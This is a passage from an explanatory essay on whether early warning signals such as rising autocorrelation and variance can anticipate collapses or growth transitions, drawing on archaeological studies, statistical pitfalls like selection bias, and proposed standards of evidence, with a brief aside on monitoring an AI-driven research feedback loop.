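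In seven of nine regions, both autocorrelation and variance rose before the collapse. Simulations suggested that uneven sampling, dating errors and the gradual loss of older remains were unlikely to explain the pattern. In a commentary on the study, *Anticipating societal collapse; Hints from the Stone Age*, Scheffer (2016) called the warning signals "universal", which overstates a result found in seven of nine regions. Neighbouring regions also shared crops, climate and migrants, so the nine regions provide fewer than nine independent tests.

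The length of warning varied widely. IFLScience, a science news site, reports that the population around Paris had grown fairly steadily for more than 1,200 years before it fell suddenly about 6,225 years ago, and that warning signs appeared about 6,800 and 6,300 years ago. The first warning therefore came about 575 years before the fall, probably too early for a farmer to act on, and the second came about 75 years before it.

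The Pueblo societies of what is now the south-western United States left much more precise records. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) uses tree rings in building timber to count how many trees people felled each year. Construction repeatedly grew and then dropped sharply, as people abandoned old settlements and changed their architecture, pottery and rituals. The study covers five such transformations between about 500 and 1300 CE.

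The team removed the slow trend from each period of growing construction and measured autocorrelation and variance in a moving window, normally 60 years long. They then compared the increases in autocorrelation with those in 1,000 randomised versions of each series. Autocorrelation and variance rose before four of the five transformations, and such a set of increases in autocorrelation would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. Maize-growing conditions predicted transformations less well, because bad spells occurred throughout the record and often no transformation followed.

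The largest change was the exception. In the late 1200s the entire remaining farming population left the Four Corners region, and neither measure had risen steadily beforehand. Scheffer and colleagues attribute this departure to outside causes, including a severe climatic downturn. They also point out that this last period was short, so they had little data. Both explanations are plausible, but they make the theory harder to refute, because any transition that occurs without the signal can be attributed to an outside shock.

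In *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* (2016), Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues compared two transformations in the same part of the country. The variance in settlement size rose before both, although only one was a critical transition of the kind the theory describes. The inhabitants therefore couldn't have told from a rise in variance which kind of change was coming.

A 60-year window also makes the method hard to apply to world output. Roodman's yearly figures begin in 1950, so the first full window ended in 2009. The trend since then would be based on windows that share most of their data.

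### Choosing cases because they collapsed

The studies of Neolithic Europe and the Pueblo societies looked at periods that researchers already knew had ended in collapse. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) showed that choosing cases this way can make a useless signal look good. They simulated populations that would die out if they fell below a certain size. Conditions in the simulation never changed, so no population was approaching a tipping point, but over a long enough time some fell below that size by chance.

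In the data leading up to 266 of these chance collapses, variance and autocorrelation often rose strongly, much more than they normally did in the same simulated system. This happened because a population that tends strongly to recover can cross the threshold only through several bad steps in quick succession. Such a run looks like a large, persistent deviation, which the method is designed to detect.

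The paper's title refers to a Californian trial that the state's Supreme Court reviewed in 1968. An expert had testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The mistake was to treat this as the chance that the defendant was innocent. Similarly, a study of past collapses can estimate how often a signal precedes a collapse, but we want to know how likely a collapse is after a signal. As in the 5% example, that also requires counting the times when the signal appeared and no collapse followed.

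We select cases of growth in the same way, studying farming and industry because they took off. A dozen other societies may have had growing trade, new tools and rising output before fading within a century, but hardly anyone searches their records for early signs of an industrial revolution.

Experiments with repeated trials avoid this bias because researchers can include the populations that survive. A model of the expected tipping process can also help. Boettiger and Hastings fitted one to the 266 chance collapses, and it produced no false alarms, though they warned that this approach isn't immune to the bias either. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) adds that transitions caused purely by chance may never be detectable in advance.

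The published record probably overstates how reliable early warnings are. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, found 229 papers that had tried early warnings on real data. About 68% reported success, 25% mixed results, 5% inconclusive results and 3% failure. None of the failures came from the social or physical sciences. Dakos and colleagues warn that in most studies the researchers already knew a tipping point had occurred, and that journals prefer positive results.

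Burthe and colleagues got much worse results when they applied the methods to 126 long-term records of plants and animals in seas and lakes, as reported in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025). For variance, 9% of the cases were true positives, 53% were false alarms and 38% were missed changes. Roughly one variance signal in seven was therefore right, and the method caught about one change in five. Autocorrelation did only slightly better, with 13% true positives.

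More recently, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reported a failure to predict the collapse of honey bee colonies. That should worry anyone who hopes to use these methods on the world economy, because beekeepers can observe many hives and learn each colony's fate within a few years. Even in theory, a warning isn't guaranteed. In the predator–prey model from *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, the predators collapse without any increase in the variation of their own numbers.

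### Whether growth can lose stability in this way

Critical slowing down is a sign that a stable state is becoming less stable, so to apply it to growth, we first have to identify the stable state. In a farming economy, it could be the subsistence income that population growth kept returning people to. But Bouscasse and colleagues estimated that population took more than a century to recover half of a loss. At that speed, over 99.3% of any deviation carries over from one year to the next. A loss of stability would have moved that share closer to 100%, a change too small to measure from early wage and population records.

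The main accounts of growth also don't require an economy to become less stable before a transition. On Hanson's account, a small new sector outgrows an old economy that may still recover from bad harvests as quickly as ever. On Roodman's hyperbola, the economy has no steady state to lose. In *The Invisible Cliff*, a model of farmers settling empty land, the population grows at a constant high rate for generations and then quickly runs into scarcity, so the growth rate gives little warning of the change.

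The method could work if the transition comes from a feedback loop that gradually strengthens. Suppose each extra unit of progress causes k further units in the next round, k² in the one after that, and so on. The total, including the original unit, is 1/(1 − k), which is 2 units when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. As k approaches 1, the effects of lucky advances last longer. This lengthening is called critical slowing down, and in this case it precedes runaway growth instead of collapse.

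The first nuclear pile, built in Chicago in 1942, is Yudkowsky's example of a sudden change, but the physicists who built it did have a warning of this kind. Enrico Fermi's team measured the neutrons as they added layers of graphite and uranium, and used the rising counts to predict the layer at which the reaction would sustain itself. They knew exactly what k (the neutron multiplication factor) was and could measure it repeatedly while they controlled the pile.

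The loop between AI and AI research is much harder to monitor. New models arrive every few months, and spending, methods and computing power all change between them. It could take years to tell whether the effects of chance advances have begun to last longer, and the loop might pass the critical point before then.

Even a real loss of stability wouldn't show which way the system will go. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026), a study of students practising mathematics, makes this point about learning, where instability may precede either a breakthrough or a decline. *On the use of instability indicators in exploring inter-decadal GDP variability* applies similar indicators to national output. If one of them rose today, a coming slump would explain it at least as well as a coming acceleration.

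### A standard of evidence

A growth signal can't be tested unless its threshold and time limit are fixed before the data arrive. Du Plessis and colleagues argue that a prediction with no time limit has no measurable skill, because the transition could always still be about to happen. Von Foerster's date for infinite population was wrong, but it was specific enough for everyone to see that. Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace of AI progress is also numerical, but it would be a better warning of a growth transition if it included a prediction of how output would change and by when.

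Setting the threshold means trading off missed transitions against false alarms. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) recommends plotting how many real events each threshold catches against how many false alarms it causes. *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping* (2026) shows that the best threshold can change over time, though in practice people would choose a fixed one. There are too few growth transitions to draw such a plot, so whoever sets the threshold has to decide openly which mistake they would rather make.

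Requiring the signal to persist is the simplest way to reduce false alarms. Suppose growth averages 2% a year, with independent yearly noise of 2 percentage points, and an observer sounds the alarm at 4%.

| What must exceed 4% | Chance of at least one false alarm in 20 years |
|---|---|
| A single year | 97% |
| A four-year average | 11% |
| An eight-year average | Under 1% |

These figures use averages that don't overlap, and recalculating the average every year would cause more false alarms. Waiting for a change in growth to persist shortens the warning, which matters because a fast transition could be over within eight years.

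Agreement between independent series can reduce false alarms without such a long wait. If two signals each precede 80% of transitions and each appear in 10% of quiet periods, independently, then both appear before 64% of transitions and in only 1% of quiet periods. Seeing both would raise a 5% chance of a transition to 77%. But if false alarms in one series coincide with false alarms in the other half the time, perhaps because the same investment boom causes both, seeing both would raise the chance to only about 40%. Two measures of software spending are therefore much weaker evidence than one measure of software spending and one of productivity in hospitals.

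We should also know the mechanism that links the signal to the transition. Fermi's counts were convincing because physicists knew why they should rise as the pile approached the critical size. A growth rate needs a similar explanation to be convincing. For a fast-growing sector, we would want to know why it won't slow down as it gets bigger, what share of the economy it can eventually take over, and which missing input could stop it. The mechanism should also predict something else we can check, such as a fall in the human labour needed along the supply chain.

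The rule then has to work on data that wasn't used to design it. Individual countries offer more cases than the world as a whole. A researcher could choose a rule using British history, apply it unchanged to Germany, Japan, South Korea and China, and see how early it would have detected their industrialisation. Failure would be a good reason to drop the rule, but success would be weaker evidence about a transition at the technological frontier, because these countries were catching up with technology that already existed.

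The same exercise should include every country with usable records, whether or not it took off, and count each false alarm, including the surges in growth since the 1950s that later faded. If 30 countries had good figures from 1870 onwards, they would provide about 210 periods of 20 years, more than the 149 needed to show that a false-alarm rate is below 2%. Wars, recessions and booms hit many countries at once, so the number of independent periods would be much smaller. These records would still be far better evidence than two transitions and a handful of quiet centuries.
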